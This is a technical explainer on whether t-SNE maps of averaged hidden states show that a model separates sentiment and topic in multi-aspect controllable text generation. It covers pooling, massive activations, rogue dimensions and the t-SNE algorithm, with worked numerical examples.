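# t-SNE plots of classifier embeddings as evidence that a model separates sentiment and topic

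## What does it mean for a model to separate sentiment and topic?

Controllable text generation aims to make a language model write text with properties chosen in advance, such as a sentiment, a topic, a length or the absence of insults. Researchers call each dimension of control an aspect, and each value within it an attribute. Sentiment is an aspect with attributes such as "positive" and "negative", and topic is an aspect with attributes such as "sports" and "business". The attributes of one aspect are usually mutually exclusive, and *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes this rule in its definition of the task.

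A multi-aspect request combines one attribute from each of several aspects. *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "joy" and "sport", where the model has to write a joyful sentence about sport.

Producing the requested sentiment and topic together is much harder than producing either one. On the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used, the open model Qwen2-7B-Instruct produced the requested sentiment 85.9% of the time and the requested topic 91.2% of the time, but both together only 62.4% of the time. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the joint figure would have been about 78% (0.859 × 0.912). The three tasks use different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the shortfall is large. Researchers who try to close this gap often plot their model's vectors as evidence that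 it keeps the attributes apart internally.

### Hidden states, generators and classifiers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. GPT-2 medium, a small older model that much of this literature uses, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state. Averaging the hidden states of a sentence's tokens gives one sentence vector. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) then turns a set of sentence vectors into a two-dimensional map on which near neighbours stay near.

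The generator is the network that writes the text. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats. An attribute classifier takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for each attribute, such as 0.9 for "joy" and 0.1 for everything else. The classifier can be a separate network or a small layer inside the generator.

Some systems use the two together. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) sets out the arithmetic of one such method, called FUDGE:

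$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i}) \cdot P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is a candidate for the next token and $a$ is the requested attribute. The generator provides the right-hand factor, and the classifier provides the one before it, an estimate of whether the finished sentence will have the attribute. Suppose that after "The team" the generator gives "lost" a probability of 0.04 and "celebrated" a probability of 0.02. The classifier puts the chance of a joyful sentence at 0.1 after "lost" and 0.9 after "celebrated". The products are 0.004 and 0.018, so "celebrated" is now more than four times as likely as "lost". *C³TG* (2025) describes a more recent system that splits the work between a language model and classifiers in the same way, with classifiers available for 17 dimensions.

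In a system like this, the classifier supplies the information about joy, and the generator itself may have no particular representation of it. It therefore matters which network produced the vectors in a plot, because tidy groups in a classifier's vectors are primarily evidence about the classifier.

### Four claims that "separates" can make

"The model separates sentiment and topic" sounds like one claim. It can mean at least four things:

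- (a) Distance: sentences with different attributes of the same aspect lie apart, positive ones here and negative ones there.
- (b) Independence: the network encodes the two aspects separately, so that changing the topic leaves the sentiment alone.
- (c) Readability: a simple classifier can predict the label from the vectors.
- (d) Control: the generator produces the attribute that the user asked for.

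Sentence vectors can encode sentiment without placing sentences of the same sentiment much closer together. For example, each vector might have 768 numbers, where one is +1 for positive sentences and −1 for negative ones, and the other 767 vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. Anyone who knows which number encodes sentiment can predict it perfectly. But two sentences of the same sentiment typically lie about 39.17 apart, and two of opposite sentiment about 39.22. A method that works from distances, as t-SNE does, therefore has almost no information about sentiment.

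A model can also place joyful and gloomy sentences far apart without representing sentiment independently of topic. Suppose that every joyful sentence in a collection is about sport and every gloomy one is about business. A network that detects only sports vocabulary will separate the two groups. But if we rewrite a joyful sentence about a football match as a joyful sentence about company earnings, its vector will land among the gloomy ones.

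Showing that topic and sentiment are independent requires a separate test, which Liu and colleagues ran. Their system splits each sentence's vector into the sum of a topic part and a sentiment part. They kept a sentence's topic part, replaced its sentiment part with one from a sentence on a different topic, generated text from the new sum, and scored the text's topic with a classifier. The topic score fell from 90.7 to 83.4 for world news and by less than three points for the other three topics. In the reverse test, they kept the sentiment part and replaced the topic part with one from a sentence of the opposite sentiment. The score for positive sentiment fell from 67.5 to 60.6, while the score for negative sentiment hardly changed.

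Removing the training term that stops the topic part from interfering with sentiment left the topic scores after a swap within a point of the full system's, but the sentiment scores fell from 60.6 to 20.7 for positive and from 98.8 to 53.9 for negative. So independence can hold in one direction and fail in the other. The reduced system still had the term that trains each part to predict its own label, so that training was not enough to make the parts independent.

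*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) gives a stark example of attributes that can be read from a representation but not controlled through it. The paper studies generators that take their instructions from a short vector, called a concept code. Small classifiers attached to the code predict four aspects of a restaurant review, including sentiment. The obvious way to request a review is to search for a code from which these classifiers predict the right attributes. The search found such codes, but the text generated from them matched the requested attributes about as often as guessing would. Across four language models, its accuracy averaged over the four aspects was between 41.5% and 46.9%, compared with about 42.5% for guessing. Much of the output was repetitive loops or fluent text unrelated to restaurants.

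Bing and Shao traced the failure to the position of the codes found by the search. On the two models they measured, these codes were three to seven times farther from the codes of real reviews than a working code was. When they estimated each code from the average of real reviews, the same trained models reached 55% to 76%, even on a combination of attributes that training had left out. The generators could therefore use the codes of real reviews, but a correct answer from the classifiers did not ensure that a code was close to them.

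Control also needs a strict definition when there are two aspects. A user who asks for a joyful sentence about sport needs both the sentiment and the topic to be right, and averaging the two accuracies can overstate how often that happens. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, re-ran a set of published systems and counted an output as correct only if both were right. One system, Prior CTG, got the sentiment right in 85.5% of outputs and the topic right in 64.9%, which averages to 75.2%, but it got both right in only 53.9%.

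A failure of joint control doesn't prove that the model mixes the two aspects internally. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked models for text at five levels of one quality, with and without a second quality in the same request, and correlated the requested level with the level that a judge model found. For humour in stories, the correlation for Llama 3.2 11B dropped from 0.81 to 0.36 when the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness, while the correlation for Qwen3 14B dropped only from 0.92 to 0.90. Labroo and colleagues say explicitly that their test measures what the user gets. A model could entangle humour and persuasion internally and still deliver the requested amount of each.

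### Why a method may want sentiment and topic close together

For many multi-aspect methods, it would be a bad sign if the sentiment data and the topic data formed two separate clouds of points, though readers may well picture this when they hear that a method "separates sentiment and topic".

The reasoning comes from *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022), whose method turns each training sentence into a point. Positive sentences occupy one region and sports sentences another, so a positive sentence about sport has to lie in both. The method therefore searches for a point where the two regions overlap, and the generator produces text from that point.

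Sentences labelled for several aspects are scarce, so Gu and colleagues took their sentiment labels from IMDb film reviews and their topic labels from AG News, a collection of news stories. Film reviews and news stories read differently whatever their sentiment or topic, and a network can easily put them in different places for that reason alone. There may then be no overlap from which to generate text that combines a sentiment with a topic. Gu and colleagues therefore add a training penalty on the distance between the centre of the sentiment data and the centre of the topic data.

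Within an aspect, however, the regions should not overlap. Nobody asks for a sentence that is both positive and negative, and a point where those two regions overlap gives the generator an ambiguous instruction. A separate training term therefore makes the attributes of each aspect easy to tell apart.

In the original experiments, removing either term lowered both the sentiment and topic scores of the generated text. Without the penalty on the gap between aspects, the sentiment score fell from 86.7% to 71.6% and the topic score from 84.8% to 75.9%. Without the term that distinguishes attributes, the sentiment score was 49.1%, no better than chance, the topic score was 41.7%, and the model could hardly produce complete text.

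When Lorandi and Belz ran this method from its released checkpoint, it scored 50.1% on sentiment, 24.9% on topic and 12.5% on both. With two sentiments and four topics, a system that ignored the request would score almost exactly the same. Lorandi and Belz don't explain the result. Scores this close to chance seem more likely to come from a request that never reached the generator than from weak control. The re-test is therefore poor evidence against the overlap idea, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on the original scores.

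Pulling the centres together also does not guarantee an overlap. Positive and negative sentences could sit to the left and right of a point, with sports and technology sentences above and below it. Sentiment and topic would then share a centre, but the positive and sports regions would not overlap. Gu and colleagues found that overlaps tend to lie in the sparse edges of the regions, so their method searches for them using a set number of the nearest sentences from each attribute. The average score over sentiment, topic and non-toxicity was 87.4% with 200 neighbours and 75.5% with 5,000, where the search amounts to taking the midpoint between the centres.

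A map with the sentiment data in one group and the topic data in another, distant group may therefore count against a method of this kind. This is not certain, because other designs do not depend on a shared region in the same way. Bing and Shao give each aspect its own section of the code and add a training term that keeps the sections at right angles to one another. Liu and colleagues keep the penalty on the gap between aspects, but note that splitting vectors as they do can still increase that distance. Their system still averaged 92.9% on a test where Gu and colleagues' method averaged 87.4%.

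Which attributes are plotted together also affects whether they look separate. Gu and colleagues projected positive, negative, sports and science/technology sentences together into two dimensions, using principal component analysis rather than t-SNE, and the positive and negative points appeared to overlap. When they projected only the positive and negative sentences, the overlap disappeared.

Zhu and colleagues train with the aim of pulling aspects together and pushing attributes apart, then check the result with t-SNE, drawing one map for sentiment and another for topic. These maps give evidence about distances within each aspect, but they don't show whether the two aspects overlap. To produce the points, Zhu and colleagues fed text responses to a classifier and averaged its token vectors. They report that sentences with different attributes occupy separate places, and they take this as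 support for their framework's "strong attribute-awareness capability".

The general inference is that if sentences with different attributes form separate coloured groups on the t-SNE map, the model is attribute-aware, meaning that it can distinguish the attributes and act on the difference.

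## How does a sentence become one vector?

A map has one point per sentence, but a network computes one hidden state per token. Researchers call the step that merges them pooling, and the simplest form is the plain average. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with hidden states $h_1$ to $h_n$, the sentence vector is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Averaging the hidden states of a 12-token sentence in GPT-2 medium turns 12 lists of 1,024 numbers into one list of 1,024. The average ignores word order, except where the network has already encoded it in the hidden states.

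### What the formula leaves open

The formula can use hidden states from any layer. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on every layer of three Llama models. Positive and negative film reviews were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers, while six emotions, such as joy and fear, were easiest to tell apart in the first few. Two plots of the same model can therefore differ only because they show different layers.

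It also doesn't say which tokens count. Software processes sentences in batches and fills up the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026), in *The Hidden States Cookbook*, write the average with a mask $m_i$, which is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i m_i h_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Without a mask to exclude padding, a 10-token sentence in a batch 40 tokens wide has 30 padding vectors in its average, and short sentences end up close together regardless of what they are about. The mask can also exclude the prompt. If a 60-token instruction precedes a 20-token response, three quarters of the unmasked average comes from the instruction. If the instruction contains the word "joyful", the points may separate because of the instruction, even if the response is not joyful.

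Generators such as GPT-2 and Llama are causal, which means that a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. In BERT, an older network that reads text but does not generate it, each token's hidden state depends on the whole sentence. In "The food was great, said nobody", a causal model computes the hidden state of "great" without access to "nobody", and this misleading vector goes into the average. In "not a great meal", the negation comes first, so the hidden state of "great" can reflect it.

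Some researchers get around this by feeding in the text twice, so that the second copy can draw on all of the first. Another remedy is to let the model continue the text and average its hidden states over the continuation. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that this gave better text vectors than the prompt's own hidden states did.

### Averages compared with single tokens

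The main alternative is to keep only the last token's vector, which in a causal model is the only one computed from the whole text. BERT has a special classification token at the start for the same purpose. Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens, and attention pooling takes a weighted average with learned weights.

A classification token at the start makes little sense in a causal model, because it can't attend to anything that follows. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tried one on Llama 3.2 3B. The token's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.30 on a five-class task and zero on a task with 14 labels. The last token and the average of the token vectors both scored between 0.85 and 0.87.

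*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling methods on 17 properties of text in three models. The score was the chance that a linear probe ranks a passage with the property above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The first token's vector scored 0.502, the last token's 0.764, and the average of the token vectors 0.770.

The closest evidence on sentiment and topic comes from film reviews and from intent classification, where the label is what a customer is asking about. Besides Di Palma and colleagues and Bogachov and colleagues, *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) tests intent classification. Bogachov and colleagues report F1 and the others report accuracy, all in per cent.

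| Study | Task and model | Last token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Palma and colleagues | Sentiment, IMDB reviews, Llama 3.2 1B | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| Di Palma and colleagues | Sentiment, SST-2 reviews, Llama 3.2 1B | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Bogachov and colleagues | 77 banking intents, Llama 3.2 1B | 90.8 | 88.7 |
| Bogachov and colleagues | 150 intents in ten domains, Llama 3.2 1B | 89.6 | 83.1 |
| *Pool Me Wisely* | Banking intents, Qwen2.5-14B | 34.5 | 85.4 |

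The average does better on sentiment, but the topic-like results conflict. On banking questions, the average trails the last token by two points in Bogachov and colleagues' study and leads it by fifty in *Pool Me Wisely*. A likely reason is that Bogachov and colleagues fine-tuned the language model together with the classifier, so the network could learn to gather what the classifier needs at the last token. Without such training, the last token mainly serves to predict the next word. In *Pool Me Wisely*, the same last-token vectors that did badly on banking questions reached 91.0% on next-token prediction, against 53.9% for the average.

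Bogachov and colleagues also added greetings and off-topic remarks to the questions. Attention pooling then did best, scoring 90.3 on the banking intents against 86.4 for averaging, presumably because it can learn to give the added text less weight.

Small gaps between scores in this literature deserve little weight. The top-scoring method in *PoolBench*, at 0.780, cuts a passage into four equal chunks, averages the token vectors in each chunk, and then averages the four results. Most passages are 300 to 500 tokens long, so the last chunk is at most three tokens shorter than the others and the method is almost identical to the plain average. It still beat the plain average by 0.010, which is more than the plain average's lead over using the last token's vector.

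### Dilution and cancellation

Suppose a single coordinate encodes sentiment, with negative words below zero and neutral words at zero. If a 20-token sentence has one token at −4 and 19 neutral ones, its average is −4/20 = −0.2, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In a five-token sentence, the same token would give an average of −0.8.

Suppose that on one coordinate, "great" is +3, "terrible" is −3 and every other word is 0. "Great food, terrible service" then averages to 0, as does "The shop opens at nine", so this coordinate can't distinguish the two sentences after averaging, though others may. Max pooling would keep the +3, and min pooling would keep the −3.

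Topic seems to survive averaging better, because it usually shows in many words. If eight of the 20 tokens in a football report ("goal", "league", "striker" and so on) each have +2 on a sport coordinate and the rest have 0, the average is 0.8. That is four times the lone sentiment word's contribution, although each word's signal is half as strong.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares pooling methods on environmental, social and governance text. Max pooling did best on the social and governance tasks, possibly because it picks up a few strong signals. Di Palma and colleagues found that plain averages were often among the best methods for film reviews, but for the six emotions, the two best methods for every model included the maximum. We would expect this if an emotion often depends on one or two words.

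The evidence on negation is harder to interpret. Agarwal compared research abstracts containing negations with versions rewritten affirmatively, and the probes scored near chance. No other pooling method solved the problem either, so averaging is probably not the cause. Several other properties tested with rewritten passages scored around 0.4, well below chance, which suggests a flaw in the test. Near-identical passages split between the training and test data could produce such scores.

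Other results go against the argument. The average gave 94% to 96% accuracy on IMDB sentiment across the three Llama models, so sentiment can survive averaging, at least in reviews with plenty of opinion words. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, grouped GPT-2 vectors into clusters and predicted each text's label from its cluster. Clusters learned on general web text predicted the sentiment of Yelp reviews, but predicting the topic of newsgroup posts with reasonable accuracy required clusters learned on the posts themselves. Sentiment can therefore be one of the larger differences between texts. However, the comparison is uneven because it set two sentiments against 20 topics, and it used the last token's vector rather than an average.

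The example with 19 neutral tokens also assumes that the network leaves them neutral, but training can change this. The dialogue system in *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2023) applies a linear layer to the hidden state at each token and trains each resulting vector to predict the attribute of the complete reply. To the extent that this works, most token vectors encode the label, and averaging dilutes it very little. Dilution is a bigger concern for the hidden states of an ordinary generator.

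### Outsized first tokens and sentence length

Suppose the first token of every sentence has a value of 1,000 on some coordinate, and all other tokens are near zero there. The first token contributes 1,000/10 = 100 to the average for a 10-token sentence and 1,000/20 = 50 to the average for a 20-token sentence. The two sentences are therefore about 50 apart on this coordinate, regardless of their meaning. If the sports sentences in a dataset are short and the business sentences are long, length alone can split them into two groups.

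Values of this size are common in language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value a "massive activation" if it is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. The largest value they measured was 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median was 0.2, and 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B, where the median was 0.3.

These values hardly depend on the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced each one in LLaMA2-7B with its mean over many texts, average accuracy on a set of standard tasks didn't change, whereas setting the values to zero lowered it from 69% to 37%. If all sentences had the same length, such a constant would mostly cancel out of the distances between their vectors.

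In LLaMA2-13B, sentence length can change the average a lot. The model's massive activations occur only at the first token, with sizes of 1,264 and 781 on two of its 5,120 coordinates. The averages for a 10-token and a 20-token sentence would lie about 74 apart on these two coordinates alone. A difference of 0.4, the median size of a single activation, on every one of the other 5,118 coordinates would amount to a distance of only about 29.

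The effect is smaller in longer texts. If the first token has a value of 1,000, its contribution to the average differs by less than 1 between sentences of 100 and 110 tokens, so maps of short sentences are affected most.

Massive activations tend to occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention from later tokens despite meaning little. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested seven Llama and Qwen models by putting each item of a model's vocabulary in first position. At least 98% of the items developed massive activations there. One or two early blocks of the network produce these activations, and blocks near the end cancel them. The length effect should therefore be strongest in the middle layers, where Di Palma and colleagues found it easiest to tell positive from negative sentiment.

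In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the cause further, to a single input coordinate of one early block. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this coordinate was 8.8 at the first token, where all the others were below 2. The block turned this into values of up to about 400, even though the input was five random tokens. They found the same mechanism in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

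GPT-2 medium has the problem too. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the length of the first token's whole vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3.

Not every model has to behave this way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation, the step that rescales hidden states. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520 in one variant and to 92 in another, and the models predicted text about as well as before.

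### Dominant coordinates and what to do about them

A few large coordinates can take over a distance because Euclidean distance squares every difference:

$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_j (x_j - y_j)^2}$$

Suppose two GPT-2 medium vectors differ by 50 on one coordinate and by 0.5 on each of the other 1,023. The first coordinate contributes 2,500 to the squared distance, or 91% of it, and all the others together contribute 256.

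*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that often just one to three "rogue" dimensions dominate such measures in contextual language models such as BERT and GPT-2. These dimensions were not the ones that mattered most to the models' behaviour. Massive activations are only one possible source of dominant dimensions. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B, and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, that are large at many tokens and do not coincide with the massive ones.

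Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which replaces each coordinate $x$ with $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation over all sentences. Every coordinate then contributes equally to squared distances on average. The effect depends on the data. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), standardising left the ranking of LLaMA2 similarities nearly unchanged on three of four sets of sentences (correlations of 0.93 to 0.96), but on the fourth the correlation was only 0.65.

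A drawback of standardising is that it also gives coordinates that contain only noise the same weight as those that encode sentiment. The outsized coordinate still tracks sentence length, although it now has no more weight than any other.

Dropping the first token from the average removes the main source of the length effect and probably loses little information. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that classifiers could not predict the topic better than chance from the positions that received the most attention.

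Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text, and leaving it out of the input often doesn't remove the attention sink or the massive activations. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds that leaving it out changes the attention sink only in the shallowest layers. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B the massive activation moves to the first full stop when the special token is missing, and leaves the full stop when the token is put back. By contrast, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 only when the special token was present.

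It is safer to keep the special token in the input but leave its vector out of the average. This isn't enough for LLaMA2-7B, where the first full stop or line break also has massive activations, so the remaining tokens are worth checking for very large values.

Another option is to scale every token's vector to length 1 before averaging, which limits the influence of any single token. Agarwal's probes scored 0.769 with this method and 0.770 with the plain average. Despite this small difference, tokens with outsized vectors may still distort a t-SNE map, because a linear probe can learn to give an outsized coordinate almost no weight, whereas Euclidean distance counts it in full.

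## How does t-SNE turn the vectors into a map?

t-SNE works from the Euclidean distances between vectors, but van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, designed it to preserve neighbourhoods rather than the distances themselves. The algorithm converts the distances into a table of neighbour probabilities and places one point per vector in the plane. It then moves the points until the distances on the map give nearly the same table.

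t-SNE does not use the labels. It computes positions from the vectors, and the researcher colours the points afterwards. When van der Maaten and Hinton mapped images of handwritten digits, an image's class determined its colour but not its position. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, notes that supervised variants do use the labels to place the points, but these are different methods.

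Labels can still affect which map is published, because a researcher may make twenty maps and choose the one whose colours separate most cleanly. Van der Maaten and Hinton thought that picking the best of several maps was far less of a problem than picking the model that does best on a test set, because a visualisation is meant for looking at the data. That reason is weaker when researchers offer the plot as evidence of attribute awareness, because they are then using it more like a test.

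Researchers often reduce the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA) before running t-SNE. PCA keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. Van der Maaten and Hinton used it to cut all their data to 30 dimensions, which saves time and removes some noise. With sentence vectors, PCA would also keep an outsized coordinate that tracks sentence length, and it could discard sentiment if sentiment accounts for little of the variation.

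### From distances to probabilities

Suppose there are two positive and two negative sentences. The squared distance is 1 between sentences of the same sentiment and 4 between sentences of opposite sentiment, so those of opposite sentiment are twice as far apart.

For each vector $x_i$, the algorithm divides a total probability of 1 among all the other vectors, with more for the nearer ones:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

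The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on $x_i$ with width $\sigma_i$. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$, the numerator is $e^{-1} = 0.3679$ for a sentence's partner and $e^{-4} = 0.0183$ for each of the two opposite sentences. Dividing by the total for all three, 0.4045, gives the partner a probability of 0.909 and each opposite sentence 0.045. The partner is therefore about 20 times as probable as an opposite sentence, which is only twice as far away.

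The user controls the widths indirectly, by choosing a perplexity:

$$\text{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the point's probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread. Perplexity works as an effective number of neighbours, since a point with equal probabilities for 30 others and zero for the rest would have a perplexity of exactly 30. The example's perplexity is 1.44 because nearly all of the probability goes to one partner. A wider curve gives a higher perplexity, so the algorithm can find the right width for each point by trial. It widens the curve if the perplexity is too low, narrows it if the perplexity is too high, and halves the remaining range each time.

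Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values for perplexity and used 40 themselves. The software that de Bodt and colleagues used has a default of 30.

t-SNE sets a separate width for each point, which removes most of the information about how spread out a group is. Suppose two groups are far apart, and all the distances inside the first are ten times those inside the second. The widths in the first group will also be ten times larger, so the probabilities within the two groups will be identical.

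The search also assigns neighbours to a point that has few close ones. A perplexity of 30 requires at least 30 neighbours with some probability. A sentence in a class of 20 shares its class with only 19 others, so some of its probability has to go to sentences from other classes, however far away they are.

The probability from $i$ to $j$ usually differs from the one from $j$ to $i$, because the two points have different widths. The algorithm averages them and divides by the number of points, $n$, so that the whole table adds up to 1:

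$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

In the example, this gives 0.227 for partners and 0.0113 for opposite sentences. If the algorithm used a single width for the whole table, a vector far from all the others would have tiny probabilities everywhere, and its point could land almost anywhere on the map without affecting the fit. Averaging prevents this by making each point's probabilities add up to more than $1/2n$.

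### Why the map stretches the gaps

The algorithm now needs the same kind of table for the points on the map, $y_1$ to $y_n$. It uses a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which is where the "t" in t-SNE comes from. It has much heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning it falls off more slowly with distance. At a distance of 3, its height is 0.1, while that of the Gaussian $e^{-d^2}$ is about 0.0001.

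The heavier tails address what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem, which is that a plane has too little room for the neighbourhoods of a high-dimensional space. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, but doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024. Eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. So if the map places near neighbours at the right distance, points at a moderate distance end up too far out. SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, used a Gaussian on the map as well as in the original space, and it pulled each of these points slightly inward. There were so many that the combined pull crushed the map towards its centre and closed the gaps between groups.

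Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, illustrate the shortage of room with ten groups in ten dimensions, all equally far apart. When they flattened each group separately and then arranged the groups to match the original distances as well as possible, the groups formed a ring with a radius of 4.4. The average group was 7.3 across, so the ring had room for about four, and the groups overlapped. t-SNE separated the groups but put some in the middle and the others in a ring around them, although no group is more central than another in the data.

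The four sentences show how much stretching the heavy tails produce. The probability for partners is 20.1 times the probability for opposite sentences, so the map has to satisfy

$$\frac{1 + D^2}{1 + d^2} = 20.1$$

where $d$ is the distance between partners and $D$ the distance between opposite sentences. If partners are 0.5 apart, $D^2$ is 20.1 × 1.25 − 1 = 24.1, and $D$ is about 4.9. A rectangle with sides of 0.5 and 4.9 reproduces the table almost exactly, with 0.227 for partners and 0.0113 or 0.0114 for opposite sentences. The distance ratio was 2 to 1 in the vectors and is about 10 to 1 on the map. With a Gaussian on the map, partners 0.5 apart would have needed a gap of only 1.8.

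The ratio of 10 is not fixed either. Several other rectangles fit the same table nearly as well, and a different perplexity changes the table itself:

| | Distance between partners | Distance between the pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Map, perplexity 1.44 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Map, perplexity 1.44 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 10 |
| Map, perplexity 1.44 | 1 | 6.2 | 6 |
| Map, perplexity 2 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 5 |

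At perplexity 1.44, the map fits the vectors perfectly only if each pair collapses into a single point and the two points are 4.4 apart. The two sentiments would look completely distinct on such a map, although in the vectors a sentence is only twice as far from sentences of the opposite sentiment as from its partner.

### Moving the points into place

To compare the two tables, the algorithm uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another:

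$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

$C$ is zero if the tables agree and positive otherwise. It increases much more when the map separates close neighbours than when it puts distant sentences together. Suppose that two sentences are close neighbours with $p = 0.2$, but the map puts them far apart, with $q = 0.01$. Their term in the sum is 0.2 × ln 20 = 0.60. If instead the sentences are distant, with $p = 0.01$, and the map puts them close together, with $q = 0.2$, the term is 0.01 × ln 0.05 = −0.03. This second error still increases $C$ slightly, because the $q$ values must add up to 1 and the excess leaves less for other pairs. A good t-SNE map therefore rarely separates close neighbours, and is more likely to put some unrelated points side by side.

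In the 2008 version, the points start at random positions very close to the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction. The algorithm then moves them step by step in the direction that lowers the cost, using the gradient

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}$$

Each pair of points acts like a spring, which pulls when $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, because the points are too far apart for their target probability, and pushes when $p_{ij}$ is smaller. With four sentences there are 12 ordered pairs, and at the start the points nearly coincide, so every $q_{ij}$ is about 1/12, or 0.083. Partners have a target $p_{ij}$ of 0.227 and attract each other, while opposite sentences have a target of 0.0113 and repel. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps, with a momentum term that carries part of each movement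 into the next.

For the first 50 steps, they also multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4, which is called early exaggeration. A later version of the algorithm multiplies by 12 for the first 250 steps, according to *Stochastic Cluster Embedding* (2021). *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) splits the gradient into attraction and repulsion, which shows that the factor strengthens only the attraction. With a factor of 12, the target for opposite sentences in the example becomes 0.136. This is above 0.083, so even opposite sentences attract each other at first, but partners attract each other about 50 times as strongly at the same distance.

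This produces tight clumps with a lot of empty space around them, so whole clumps can move past one another before the factor returns to 1. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves that this phase separates round clusters that are far enough apart in the original data. But Coda and colleagues warn that if the data are only weakly clustered, the phase has to end early, or false clusters can form.

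The function that t-SNE minimizes has many local minima, which are arrangements that no small movement can improve, so the final map depends on where the points start. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017), a random start tangled even a straight line. Parts of it interlocked during early exaggeration, and the later steps couldn't undo this. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of their maps varied little between runs, but two maps of equal quality can still arrange their groups differently. Coda and colleagues point out that with a random start, the groups' relative positions after early exaggeration are meaningless.

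Many researchers therefore start from a PCA plot of the data, which is also the default in the software that de Bodt and colleagues used. *Statistical embedding* (2021) summarises experiments by Kobak and Linderman in which this preserved the large-scale arrangement much better than a random start did. Repeating the run is still an easy way to check a map made from a random start, and *The Tree-SNE Tree Exists* (2025) reasonably suggests that structure is more trustworthy if it persists across different starting positions. Repeated runs from the same PCA plot can't provide this check, since their maps will match almost automatically.

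### What a finished map can tell the reader

The axes of a t-SNE map mean nothing. The loss depends only on distances between points, so rotating or flipping the map doesn't change it. Even if positive sentences are on the left and negative ones on the right, "left" doesn't correspond to a direction in the network. De Bodt and colleagues recommend leaving out the tick marks, and perhaps the axis labels too.

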